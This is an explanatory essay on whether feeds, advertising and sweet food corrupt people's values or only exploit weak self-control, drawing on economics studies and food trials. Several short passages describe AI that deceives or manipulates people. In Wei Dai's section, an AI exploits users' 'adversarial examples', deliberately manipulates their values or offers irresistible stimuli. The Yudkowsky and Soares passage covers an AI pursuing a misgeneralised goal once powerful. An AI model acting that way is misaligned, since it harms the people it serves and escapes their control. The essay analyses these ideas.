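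Nguyen does not think value capture is always bad. People often choose it, and many buy a Fitbit because they hope the numbers will motivate them to exercise. He is undecided about whether it violates their autonomy. His main objection is that people are better served by values they can adjust to their own lives. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to advance up the standard scale of difficulty, as most beginners do, and was miserable. He started looking for elegant climbs instead and came home happy. He could tell from his dread that the first goal didn't suit him, and he was free to change it, whereas a Twitter user can't change how the site counts likes. Institutions need a measure to stay the same across thousands of people, so it fits each of them poorly.

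This explains why the new value is worse for the person who holds it, which Yudkowsky and Barrett do not. But it has less to do with superstimuli than it first appears, because a step count doesn't exaggerate anything that humans evolved to seek, and nobody has to optimise it for each user. The law school ranking appeared in a magazine, where every reader saw the same list.

### Values on unfamiliar ground

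Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, extended the worry to powerful AI in two short 2018 posts, both listed on the Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* page. Dai started from machine learning, where an image classifier trained on ordinary photographs may fail on kinds of pictures missing from its training, a problem called distributional shift. Someone can also search for an "adversarial example", an input that makes the classifier fail. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be free of the same faults. They may be a sensible guide only in a small range of possible situations, roughly the ones people are used to.

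Suppose a computer game accidentally evolves creatures that seem to be conscious. May the player switch it off? Does it matter if she saves the game first, or if she saves it but never intends to resume? If two identical copies are running, may she delete one? Most people have no steady intuitions about these questions. Leaving the game on isn't a safe default either, because it might use resources that could do more good elsewhere.

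Dai suggests that moral judgement may go wrong outside its familiar range, as a gull chick's pecking does when the chick sees the rod, and that a powerful optimiser would keep taking people past that range. An AI might do this while sincerely trying to help, because looking for whatever its user would like most would in effect be a search for the user's adversarial examples.

An invented example shows why a harder search can make this worse. An assistant looks through 1,000 familiar options and 1,000 strange ones for whichever its user will rate highest. Each rating combines the option's worth, meaning the value the user would put on it after full reflection, with an independent error:

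rating = worth + error

Worth follows a bell curve in both groups, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The errors also average 0, but their standard deviation is 0.5 for familiar options and 3 for strange ones. On average, the top-rated familiar option has a rating of about 3.6 and a worth of 2.9, while the top-rated strange option has a rating of about 10.2 and a worth of 1.0. The assistant will nearly always choose the strange option, which on average is better for the user than a random pick but worth 1.9 less than the top-rated familiar option. If the assistant searches a million options of each kind, this loss rises to about 2.8.

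In this example the user makes a bad judgement, but her values stay the same. Dai also described ways an AI might change the values themselves. It could offer new pleasures that some part of a person can't resist, as video games already do for some people, or produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. It could also give people power faster than they can learn to handle it.

Other people's AIs might corrupt people's values on purpose. Dai thought attackers would have the advantage because manipulation is easy to measure. An attacker can check whether the target has adopted the new value, and an AI can learn from the result. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to specify that difference. Blocking all outside influence would also block the conversations through which people's values improve.

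Other AI safety researchers doubted the analogy. They argued that people can often notice when a situation is beyond their competence and stop to reason, whereas classifiers fail on images barely different from those in their training. Explicit reasoning, they added, has worked well in environments very unlike those humans evolved in. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can each correct errors in the other, but expected this check to fail under heavier pressure. He suggested that cults and Nazism may be cases where human persuaders have already overcome it.

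One reader asked how a person's values could be mistaken if they are themselves the standard. Dai had no formal answer, but he thought that responses outside the familiar region were close to random and that it would be odd to treat them as what someone really wants. That is plausible for the player puzzling over her game, but less obviously so for someone who has settled into a new value and is happy with it.

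### Two arguments about sweeteners

Sweet food also appears in a different argument about AI, which people often confuse with this one. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make that argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains that natural selection favoured ancestors who found energy-rich food, but did so by making them enjoy the taste of sugar. Their descendants invented sucralose, which satisfies a sweet tooth but provides no energy. Soares made the same point with Oreos and Doritos on the podcast Clearer Thinking. An AI trained to win human approval might likewise acquire some odd preference that coincided with approval during training, and pursue it with terrible results once it had the power to.

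In this argument, humans stand in for the AI, and evolution stands in for the company training it. Sucralose didn't corrupt what people want, since they had the same taste for sweetness before it existed. Yudkowsky and Soares also don't think a desire is defective because it misses evolution's target. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page on the book's website, describes love and friendship as by-products of the same evolutionary process and no less precious for it.

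The charge against engineered stimuli is that an optimiser can spoil what humans want. This is separate from the warning about trained AIs. If decades of sucralose had left people's tastes unchanged, that warning would be just as strong, but the charge would have one less example to support it. Conversely, an AI that did exactly what its maker intended could still damage its users' values if its maker had asked it to get clicks.

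### What the view has to show

For the corruption view to be right, four things must be true:

1. **People's wants change.** A gamer who plays until he collapses may have been overpowered by a want he already had.

2. **The change lasts.** If people recover as quickly as Barrett's escaped animal, they need different surroundings more than they need their values repaired.

3. **The change is for the worse by the person's own standard.** Asking people whether they are happy with the change isn't enough, because it may have altered the standard they use to answer.

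4. **Stronger optimisation changes people more.** The computer scientist Stuart Russell has claimed that systems built to maximise clicks learn to change their users, which would be one way for this to happen. If heavily optimised products turned out to shift wants no more than crude ones do, today's feeds would tell us little about superhuman systems, even if the feeds did some harm of their own.

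## The view that they exploit weak self-control and leave values intact

Behavioural economists have the less alarming explanation that a gamer who can't stop has kept his values but fails to act on them. On this view, engineered stimuli widen the gap between what people want and what they do, and people mainly need help closing it.

Economists look for weak self-control by comparing the choices people make in advance with the choices they make in the moment. Suppose a woman decides on Monday to spend 30 minutes on Instagram the next day, and then spends 90. She might have changed her mind. But if she would pay for a tool that holds her to 30 minutes, she probably expected to break her plan and didn't want to.

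### One user, two selves

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan describe a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. Her host concludes that she loves chips and refills the bowl, but she may have been hoping he would take it away. The paper uses this example to build a model of a feed.

The model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, who see one item at a time. With probability p, which Kleinberg and his co-authors call the content's "moreishness", an item appeals to the impulsive self and the user continues to the next one without thinking. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay.

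Each item is worth v on average to the reflective self while she remains interested, and costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item she remains interested with probability q, so her interest lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. She then wants to leave, but can't until an item fails to tempt the impulsive self, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. Therefore:

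items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Take v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, and let the platform make its content more moreish:

| Moreishness p | Items viewed | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 (five-sixths) | 10 | 0 |
| Higher | 0 | 0 |

Engagement doubles while the value the user gets from a visit falls to zero. Beyond that point, her reflective self expects a visit to leave her worse off, so she stops opening the app. The platform records her sessions getting longer until she suddenly quits.

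If the platform had instead made its content interesting for longer, raising q from 0.8 to 0.83, the user would again have viewed six items rather than five, but their value to her would have risen from 5 to 6. An A/B test that counted items could not tell this improvement from the increase in moreishness, which lowered the value she got by a point. The platform in the model makes this mistake even though its only aim is to please its users.

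Moreish content isn't always bad for the user. If raising p to 0.5 also increased the average item's value from 2 to 2.5, the visit would be worth 6.5 to her, more than with no temptation.

The model isn't evidence that people's values stay intact, because it assumes they do. It treats the reflective self's preferences as the user's actual preferences, and nothing the user watches changes what she wants later. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that in models of addiction, past use usually does affect what people want later.

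### Paying people to use their phones less

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured both failures of self-control and the effect of past use on current use. They recruited American adults with Android phones through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not mention phones or social media. Their main analysis covers 1,933 people who completed the experiment between March and July 2020. An app on each phone recorded the time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together averaged 153 minutes a day at the start. About 42 per cent of participants thought they used their phones the right amount, and nearly all the others thought they used them too much.

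The researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the six apps over three weeks. These people cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that.

Separately, 60 per cent of participants received a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps. Nobody paid them to use it, but 89 per cent set a limit low enough to restrict them at some point, and 78 per cent still had one in the final weeks. Their app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. On average they would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which is hard to explain unless they expect to use the apps more than they want to. The two treatments also improved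 survey answers about addiction and well-being two to three times as much for participants who had most wanted to cut down as for the others.

However, the limits led people to spend about 12 of the 22 minutes saved on other apps on the same phone. The payments caused no detectable shift of this kind.

Allcott and colleagues define digital addiction as a combination of habit formation and self-control problems. Habit formation means that using an app now increases demand for it later. The evidence is that people who were paid to use apps less continued to use them less after the payments stopped. Self-control problems mean using an app more than one would have chosen in advance, and the evidence is that people wanted limits on their own use.

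The researchers estimated the size of each with a model in which past use builds up a "habit stock" that raises later demand and fades over time:

next stock = ρ × (current stock + current use)

Each period lasts three weeks, and the estimate of ρ is about 0.3. An extra minute a day in one period raises use by about 0.34 minutes a day in the next, and by a further 0.10 in the period after that if use then isn't otherwise disturbed. In the model, temptation is equivalent to a subsidy of $1.09 an hour. A tax of that size would bring people's use down to what they would choose in advance. The model predicts these long-run averages:

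| Case | Minutes a day |
|---|---|
| Actual use | 153 |
| No self-control problems | 105 |
| No habit formation | 78 |
| Neither | 54 |

The study's best-known finding, that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use, corresponds to the 48-minute difference between the top two rows. Only about half of that is the direct effect of temptation, since removing temptation would reduce use by 24 minutes if habits didn't form. The other half arises because giving in to temptation increases later demand.

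Habit formation therefore matters more than temptation in this model. Because habit formation is a real change in later demand, the study is harder to cite as evidence that feeds leave people's wants alone. The change need not be harmful, since someone who has learned to find good videos has more reason to return. The experiment also doesn't show whether the change was an acquired taste, an automatic habit or a new pastime that people took up while the payments kept them off their phones. Most of the change had faded within six weeks, as people drifted back towards their earlier, heavier use.

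Participants predicted quite accurately that the payments would have a lasting effect, yet they barely reduced their use in the three weeks before the payments began, when doing so would have made the later cuts easier. This reduction was about 12 per cent of what the model predicts for people who take full account of their future habits.

The 31 per cent estimate is less certain than the 16 per cent fall, which the researchers observed directly. The model implies that the effect of the limits should grow as old habits weaken, but the observed effect shrank slightly. People may have lost some motivation, or habits may respond differently to limits than to payments. Participants also received guidance in the surveys on setting their limits, so a tool left in a settings menu would probably reduce use by less. Weighting the sample to resemble the US population, however, increases the estimate.

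People also differ widely from this average. *Digital addiction*, a later policy paper by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), reports that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. It estimates that overuse costs American users about $20 billion a year, but it also cites estimates that a single platform gives its users between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value, so people can overuse a platform and still be better off having it. The data predate much of the growth in short video feeds, which may be harder to resist.

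### Leaving only if everyone leaves

Some people with good self-control still use a platform they wish didn't exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues studied this among American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025) and summarised the results in a policy paper, *Product market traps in social media* (2026).

Researchers asked more than 1,000 students how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students had reason to answer honestly, because the researchers would later draw an amount at random and offer it only to those whose answers implied they would accept it. On average, users wanted $55 to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram. When the researchers told them that the other participants at their university would also be asked to quit, the averages fell to $39 and $37.

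The researchers then asked about a deal in which every participant at the university, including the person answering, would leave the platform. The average TikTok user would now pay $24 for this, and the average Instagram user $6. Non-users would pay even more. Among users who wanted everyone to leave, the most common main reason for staying was fear of missing out, given by 76 per cent on Instagram and 40 per cent on TikTok.

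These students may use Instagram exactly as much as they planned to. To keep up with their friends, they have to be on Instagram because their friends are, and a time limit on their own phones wouldn't change that. The study supports the claim that heavy use can coexist with a stable wish for something else, but weak self-control isn't the main explanation. Weak self-control and social pressure can also make each other worse. Allcott and colleagues note that one person's overuse may make a platform harder for others to leave.

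The answers were not entirely consistent. About 60 per cent of TikTok's users put a negative value on its presence on campus, but only 33 per cent said they would prefer to live in a world without it. For Instagram, the figures were 46 and 57 per cent. But four weeks without an app on one campus is different from a world without it, and students may differ from older users.

### What Twitter showed people and what they asked for

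People may also want different content from what a feed shows them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated each tweet, in random order and without being told which list it came from, and said whether they wanted to see more like it.

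Overall, users very slightly preferred the tweets chosen by the engagement ranking, by 0.06 standard deviations (SD). For political tweets, they preferred the chronological list, by 0.18 SD. The tweets in the engagement ranking expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD). Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend longer on the site, so time spent was a poor guide to what users wanted to read about politics, though not obviously to what they wanted from the rest of the feed.

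Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranking, almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement ranking.

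So people's considered requests can be as partisan as their clicks. The simulation had little to choose from, however, and the engagement ranking had picked about half of it. Civil tweets from political opponents may have been scarce. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side. (Whether such feeds have lasting political effects is a separate question.)

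### Do people go back to what they wanted?

If the self-control view is right, people who are given a commitment device (a tool that restricts their own later choices) or a feed ranked by what they say they want should return to what they wanted before. If a feed has changed their values, they should leave the device switched off or ask for more of the same content.

The time limits in *Digital Addiction* are the best evidence for this prediction so far, since most people chose to use them and kept doing so. Allcott and colleagues are now studying how strict such a tool should be. The original experiment randomly assigned people to versions that let them extend a limit at once, after two, five or twenty minutes, or not at all. If temptation passes quickly, even a short wait may be enough for people to choose as they would have in advance. The same reasoning suggests that addictive features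 can be distinguished from merely enjoyable ones by whether they make people want to restrict their future use or allow more of it.

A short interruption may work even without a limit on use. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Seeing Your Mindless Face*, built an app that periodically interrupted short videos with a live view of the user's face, a selfie, the user's name or a black screen. The interruptions helped viewers stop of their own accord in a laboratory test with 84 people. The black screen was meant as a control, but it was the version people most wanted to use. Some said they preferred their faint reflection in it to the camera image. A laboratory session can't show whether they would still want the app after a month.

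Platforms have run much bigger tests of survey-based ranking. Meta asked Facebook users how well a video matched their interests, trained a model to predict their answers and used its predictions to help rank short videos. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), in a test on more than 10 million users this change increased high ratings by 5.4 per cent, reduced low ones by 6.84 per cent and raised total engagement by 5.2 per cent. Under the two-self model, these results look more like the effect of better content than of more moreish content.

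But it doesn't show that people returned to what they had wanted earlier. The survey score was only one part of a formula that still included engagement. The question was also about the video, not whether the person wanted to be watching at all, so someone could answer favourably and still regret watching, just as she can truthfully say she likes crisps while regretting that she finished the bag.

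Another survey question developed at Meta is even further from testing what people want on reflection. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked people how likely they were to come back to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. A user who wants to quit but knows she won't should answer "very likely". The survey answers predicted next-day visits better than clicks and likes did, and using them in the ranking increased both engagement and return visits in a 14-day experiment.

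Ranking by people's broader values comes closer to what the view requires. For one experiment in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), 141 people compared two versions of their own Twitter feed, one ranked for engagement and the other for a value they held strongly, and picked the one that better reflected that value. This tests whether people can recognise such a feed, which they would need to do before choosing it, but not whether they would keep using it.

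### If stated wants have changed too

Critics can reply that a commitment device only helps people do what they now say they want. Before he first opened a video app, for example, a man might have chosen to watch 20 minutes a day. Five years later, he sets a limit of 90 minutes and keeps to it. A researcher would count this as support for the self-control view, even though the amount the man considers reasonable has more than quadrupled.

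The participants in *Digital Addiction* were already using social media when the researchers first asked them about their ideal use, so that use may have shaped their answers. The Twitter audit has a similar weakness, because its chronological list came from accounts that people followed, some of which they may have found through the engagement ranking. Teenagers may have no earlier preference to recover. Allcott and colleagues suggest that adolescents may not yet have settled views about how much social media is good for them, and so may have little interest in limits.

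One response is to rely on second-order preferences, which may be harder to shift. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, give the example of a fast-food restaurant, which can change what a person wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. They argue that a recommender should learn such wishes so that it can tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones. As an example of a welcome change, one of them dislikes mushrooms but would be glad to acquire the taste. But they concede that a recommender built to respect second-order preferences could aim to change those too, and that nobody knows how easy this would be.

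Researchers could test the self-control view by asking people, before they open their first account, how much they want to use a feed and what they want from it. They could ask again years later, both during normal use and after a long break. If the answers after the break matched the original ones, that would support the view much more strongly than evidence from time limits can.

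## The view that shaped tastes are ordinary tastes

If such a study found that a feed had changed what its users wanted, and that the change lasted through a long break from the feed, critics would call this damage. Defenders of consumer choice would ask why a person's earlier wants should count for more than their later ones. People pick up nearly all their tastes from their surroundings, and on this view a taste is no worse because somebody made money by spreading it.

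### Galbraith's demons and Hayek's novels

Economists had much the same argument about advertising. The usual case for producing more goods was that consumers badly wanted them. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) replied that this case fails if production creates the wants it satisfies. He imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. Galbraith thought we should applaud the man's search for these goods if he did nothing to bring on the demons. But if he cultivated them himself, and every purchase stirs them up further, he might do better to get rid of some demons than to buy more goods.

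Galbraith thought that wants spread partly by imitation, as people come to want what their neighbours buy, and partly through advertising. He argued that hungry people want food without being persuaded, so a want that takes an expensive campaign to create can't be very urgent. He concluded that economists can't assume people are better off at a higher level of production, because the extra goods may only satisfy extra wants. This is a milder charge than corruption, because it implies that consumers end up where they started rather than worse off.

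Friedrich Hayek accepted that we learn most of our wants from other people, but denied that a want's origin has any bearing on its importance. In a 1961 essay, reprinted in the Mises Institute's *Hayek for the 21st Century* (2025), he wrote that our innate wants are probably only food, shelter and sex, and that we learn the rest by seeing what other people enjoy. Nobody wanted literature before somebody produced it, and Hayek did not invent his own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope. Schools try to give children a taste for poetry, but that doesn't make poetry worthless to the adults who still read it.

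Manufacturers sometimes say the same about their own products. The Independent Institute's *Steve Jobs and John Kenneth Galbraith on the Dependence Effect* quotes Jobs, Apple's co-founder, telling an interviewer in 1998 that "people don't know what they want until you show it to them".

Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want, but he was confident that none could. Each seller competes with all the others, and he thought that the example of other consumers influences people far more than any seller does. So part of the disagreement is about how much control a single company can have, and that may have changed since 1961.

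### Explaining new behaviour with old tastes

Stigler and Becker (1977) went further than Hayek. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, they proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people. They admitted that nobody could prove this directly, but recommended it as a method because an economist who explains new behaviour by a new taste stops looking for any other cause.

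Stigler and Becker's main example is music. Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music a person hears, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. They suggest that the listener wants "music appreciation", which she produces from her time and her skill as a listener. As an invented example, suppose an hour of her time is worth $15. As a beginner she gets one unit of appreciation from an hour, so a unit costs her $15. After years of listening she gets three, so a unit costs $5. She consumes more appreciation because it has become cheaper, although she values each unit as she did before. Stigler and Becker call the accumulated skill "consumption capital".

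Heroin works the other way round, because each use reduces the euphoria that later doses produce and so makes euphoria more expensive. If the user's demand for euphoria doesn't fall much as its price rises, he takes more heroin and gets less euphoria. Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking describes a similar pattern, but in the price explanation the user's tastes stay fixed.

Stigler and Becker also answered Galbraith directly, arguing that an advertisement changes what people believe about a product but not their tastes. An advertisement for jewellery may persuade a woman that a necklace will bring her more prestige. She will then pay more for it, though she cares about prestige no more than before.

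The theory defends consumers' choices less than it seems to. The knowledge that advertising supplies can be "real or fancied", so the model fits a deceived buyer as well as one who has learned something true. Stigler and Becker say that heroin users are better off than if others had stopped them from using it, but only if they accurately anticipated the harm.

A writer in Mises Daily objected that Stigler and Becker had ruled out changes of taste by definition, since they relabel any apparent change as a change in consumption capital. This is a fair reply to anyone who cites the theory as evidence that feeds don't change tastes. If a teenager who used to enjoy reading now finds books dull, it matters little to her whether an economist calls this a change of taste or a loss of reading capital.

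### Addiction with foresight

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, extended the idea to people who think ahead. They count television, work and religion among the things that can be addictive, along with cocaine and cigarettes. Like the later model in *Digital Addiction*, theirs has a stock of past use that makes further use more valuable and fades over time, here at a rate δ. If the good is harmful, the stock also does damage, and the damage grows faster as the stock gets bigger. A forward-looking person weighs the two. Becker and Murphy call a good potentially addictive for someone if using more of it now leads them to use more later. With slightly simplified symbols, this happens when

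(σ + 2δ)a > b

Here a is how much each unit of stock adds to the value of using one more unit now, b is how much it adds to the harm from building up the stock further, and σ is the rate at which the person discounts the future.

If a woman discounts the future at 10 per cent a year (σ = 0.1) and her stock fades at 20 per cent a year (δ = 0.2), σ + 2δ is 0.5. If a is 2 and b is 0.6, the left side is 1.0, which exceeds b, so the good is addictive for her. If a is only 1, the left side is 0.5, which is below b. Past use still makes another session more attractive, but she sees the costs rising and cuts back. For a less patient woman who discounts the future at 30 per cent but is otherwise the same, the left side is 0.7, so she could become addicted.

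When past use has a strong enough effect, the model has a threshold. A person's use falls to zero below the threshold and climbs to a high level above it. A stressful year can push someone over the threshold and leave them there. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why many people quit strong addictions abruptly rather than gradually.

The model implies that a heavy user of feeds may have chosen heavy use knowing where it would lead. Becker and Murphy accept that addicts are often unhappy, but say they would be even unhappier without the addictive good. Addicts in the model would never pay to restrict their later choices, because they follow a single consistent plan. This prediction is hard to reconcile with the behaviour of participants in *Digital Addiction*, who gave up money to keep their time limits and barely cut their use before the payments began.

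The evidence for foresight comes mostly from cigarettes. If smokers think ahead, a price rise they expect next year should reduce their smoking this year. *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction* (Becker, Grossman and Murphy, 1990) estimated that a 10 per cent price rise lasting one period cuts smoking by 3 per cent in that period and by about 0.7 per cent in the period before. A permanent 10 per cent rise cuts smoking by 4 per cent at first and by 7.5 per cent in the long run.

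The main objection is that the same test finds foresight even for products that are not addictive. Auld and Grootendorst (2004), in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, applied it to national or regional totals, as many such studies do, and found that milk, eggs and oranges also appeared rationally addictive. Their simulations showed that this is likely whenever consumption of a product changes slowly from one period to the next. Other economists have since devised a test that finds rational addiction for cigarettes but not for milk. But even sound evidence of foresight would not rule out weak self-control, since a smoker who expects to give in next year also has a reason to cut down before the price goes up.

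Foresight also seems to vary between people. *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* found that younger and less educated smokers behaved much more short-sightedly than others. This is a problem for a theory applied to products that many people start using as teenagers.

Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that, 11 years after the Surgeon General's 1964 report on the dangers of smoking, the information had reduced American cigarette consumption per person by 34 per cent. To them this shows that smokers consider the future. It also suggests that many people had taken up smoking without knowing how much it could harm them, and Stigler and Becker's defence of the heroin user doesn't cover these people. Feed users may be in a similar position, because nobody has yet established the effects of decades of use.

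### Novels, radio and television

Defenders of consumer choice can also point to earlier alarms about new media. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported on hundreds of children aged 6 to 16. She judged more than half of them to be severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema, and compared their listening to an alcoholic's drinking. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, places Preston's study in a long series of such alarms. Eighteenth-century critics worried about "reading mania", and in the 1950s the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham helped to bring about restrictions on comic books, which he blamed for delinquency. Concern then turned to television. Pessimists Archive's *Too Much Too Much* quotes a *New York Times* piece that said of a young reader of dime novels, "He comes from a good family, but he yearned to be a bandit."

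Orben, a psychologist at Cambridge, describes a cycle in which the public becomes alarmed about a new technology, and politicians gain attention by sharing the alarm and asking scientists for answers. The scientists have no general theory to build on, so they start from the beginning. Before they have finished, a newer technology arrives and the public worries about that instead.

Orben's account of earlier worries about new media doesn't support the conclusion that the alarm about feeds will look equally silly in fifty years. Pessimists Archive presents the cycle as a series of discoveries that the old medium was harmless after all, but Orben says that evidence never settled the earlier worries and that people simply moved on. Those who grew up with television also judge it by tastes that television helped to form, so their lack of concern is weak evidence that it did nothing to them. Orben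 expects that someone will eventually invent a harmful technology, if nobody has already, and complains that researchers are badly prepared to recognise it.

The alarm about feeds also has a basis that earlier alarms lacked, because a feed adjusts to each user while she is using it. Broadcasters measured their audiences, but everyone who tuned in heard the same programme. Orben and Nathan Matias of Cornell University made a related point in a 2025 article in *Science*. In the University of Cambridge's account of the article, Matias says that online products change daily or weekly "and adapt to individuals", so a study can be out of date before researchers finish it.

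Hayek relied on rival sellers and the example of other people to stop any one producer from determining what someone wants. A personalised feed chooses which sellers' advertisements and which friends' posts a user sees. She can still close the app and talk to people elsewhere, so the company's control is far from complete, but it is greater than a 1950s soap manufacturer's. This doesn't show that feeds use that control to change what people want, but it does make the failure of earlier alarms a poor guide to whether they do.

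### What platforms say

Platforms defend themselves with arguments similar to Hayek's. Nick Clegg, then a vice-president at Facebook, argued in a 2021 essay, *You and the Algorithm*, that a person's feed depends heavily on their own choices, such as whom they befriend and what they click on. He added that promoting extreme content would be bad business, because advertisers don't want to appear next to it. Meta can also cite its survey-based ranking of short videos, which raised both satisfaction and engagement.

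Clegg's first point depends on clicks being a good record of what people want, which they were not for political posts on Twitter. His second point is a reason for a company to avoid repellent content, but not to limit the time people spend on content that advertisers like.

Companies also have some scientific support. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, note that randomised trials of social media tend to find small, conflicting or null effects, and that reviewers often conclude from this that people worry too much. A trial that takes some people off a platform for a month, however, can't measure what ten years of use by nearly everyone has done to their tastes. Orben and Matias accuse technology companies of using the slow pace of research to resist regulation. Matias says that some executives have allegedly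 demanded causal evidence before they would pay for safety work, while declining to fund the studies that could supply it. (Companies' defences in court raise separate questions.)

### Changes that people would reject

A defender of this view can accept that feeds greatly change what people want. The view would be hard to defend if people rejected their new wants once they knew how they had acquired them, and if the feeds had created those wants by means people would not have accepted in advance.

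Regretting a taste, or having acquired it through objectionable means, isn't enough on its own to set it apart from an ordinary taste. A man whose friend introduces him to fine wine may come to wish he still enjoyed the cheap kind, but the friend did nothing he would have objected to. A woman might learn that she first loved a song because a record company had bribed radio stations to play it, and still love it.

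Researchers could look for cases that meet both conditions. They could use each person's own records to show a random half of an app's heavy users how the company had tested and adjusted their feeds, and ask whether they would have agreed to this at the start. They could then offer both halves a new feed that ignores past behaviour. If most of the informed users approved of the methods and kept their old feeds, Hayek's side would have good evidence that these are tastes like any others. If they objected, switched and still craved the old content months later, the comparison with Jane Austen would be much harder to defend. Philosophers would still disagree about whether an informed user's approval makes a preference her own, because the feed may also have shaped the judgement behind that approval.

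## Whether repeated exposure changes taste in food

Critics and defenders of engineered products disagree about what it would mean for a product to change someone's tastes. Food is the easiest case for checking whether products do this at all, because researchers can assign people a diet, give them samples with measured amounts of sugar, fat or salt, and ask how much they like each one. Hall's trials measured how much people ate, but other trials have measured whether people's liking for foods changes after weeks or months on a different diet.

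Two of these studies seem to contradict each other. In one, two small servings of yoghurt a day changed people's preferences within eight weeks, but in the other, six months of sweeter or less sweet food had no detectable effect.

### Two yoghurts a day

In *Habitual daily intake of a sweet and fatty snack modulates reward processing*, Edwin Thanarajah, DiFeliceantonio and colleagues (2023) studied 49 adults of healthy weight in Germany. For eight weeks, 26 added two servings a day of a fatty, sugary yoghurt to their normal diet, and the other 23 added two daily servings of a yoghurt lower in fat and sugar. Both yoghurts had just under 80 calories per serving, because the leaner one had more protein. The paper's percentages imply that the richer yoghurt supplied only about 4 grams more fat and 7 grams more carbohydrate a day than the leaner one.

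Before and after the eight weeks, participants tasted four puddings with between 0 and 15.6 per cent fat, and four apple juices with increasing amounts of added sugar. They rated how much they wanted and liked each one. Compared with the other group, people who had eaten the rich yoghurt came to want and like the fat-free pudding less. Given the group sizes, the published test statistics correspond to differences of about 1.1 standard deviations of the change in wanting and 0.7 of the change in liking. These are big effects, though small studies tend to exaggerate the effects they detect.

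The result also doesn't fit a simple shift towards fat, because the rich-yoghurt group came to want the fattiest pudding less too. For liking, the overall test across the four puddings found no significant difference (p = 0.31), and the drop for fat-free pudding comes from a single comparison, which the researchers made because animal experiments had led them to expect that drop. For wanting, the paper reports an overall p-value of 0.039, but the F statistic printed beside it (2.56, with 3 and 135 degrees of freedom) corresponds to about 0.058, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

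Brain scans also showed that, after eight weeks of rich yoghurt, a picture announcing a sip of milkshake produced a stronger response in the midbrain, where many dopamine neurons are. The milkshake itself produced a stronger response in the insula, which processes taste. In a task unrelated to food, participants predicted from a tone whether they would see a face or a house, and activity in several brain regions followed their prediction errors more closely than before. Edwin Thanarajah and colleagues conclude that the snack had rewired circuits for reward and learning. A stronger brain response alone doesn't show that people wanted or enjoyed the milkshake more.

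Weight gain can't explain the differences, because body mass index rose very slightly and by similar amounts in both groups. German research bodies, a medical foundation and a research centre funded the study, none of them a food company. The final tests took place at the end of the eight weeks, and the paper reports no tests after people stopped eating the yoghurt.

### Six months of more or less sweetness

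The World Health Organization advises people to make their whole diet less sweet, whether the sweetness comes from sugar, fruit or artificial sweeteners. Several health agencies say the reason is that eating sweet things creates a sweet tooth. Čad, Mars and colleagues tested this in *The Sweet Tooth Trial*, which studied 180 healthy Dutch adults between 2020 and 2024. They randomly assigned each person to a diet of low, regular or high sweetness for six months and supplied about half of their food, all from ordinary supermarkets. Participants thought the study was about how the colour, taste and texture of food affect eating habits, and only 17 guessed its real purpose.

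Participants chose the other half of their food themselves, and the three diets ended up closer together than planned:

| Diet | Sweet share of food supplied | Planned share of calories from sweet food | Actual share before | Actual share during |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 10–15% | 20% | 14% |
| Regular | 35% | 25–30% | 21% | 21% |
| High | 80% | 40–45% | 23% | 27% |

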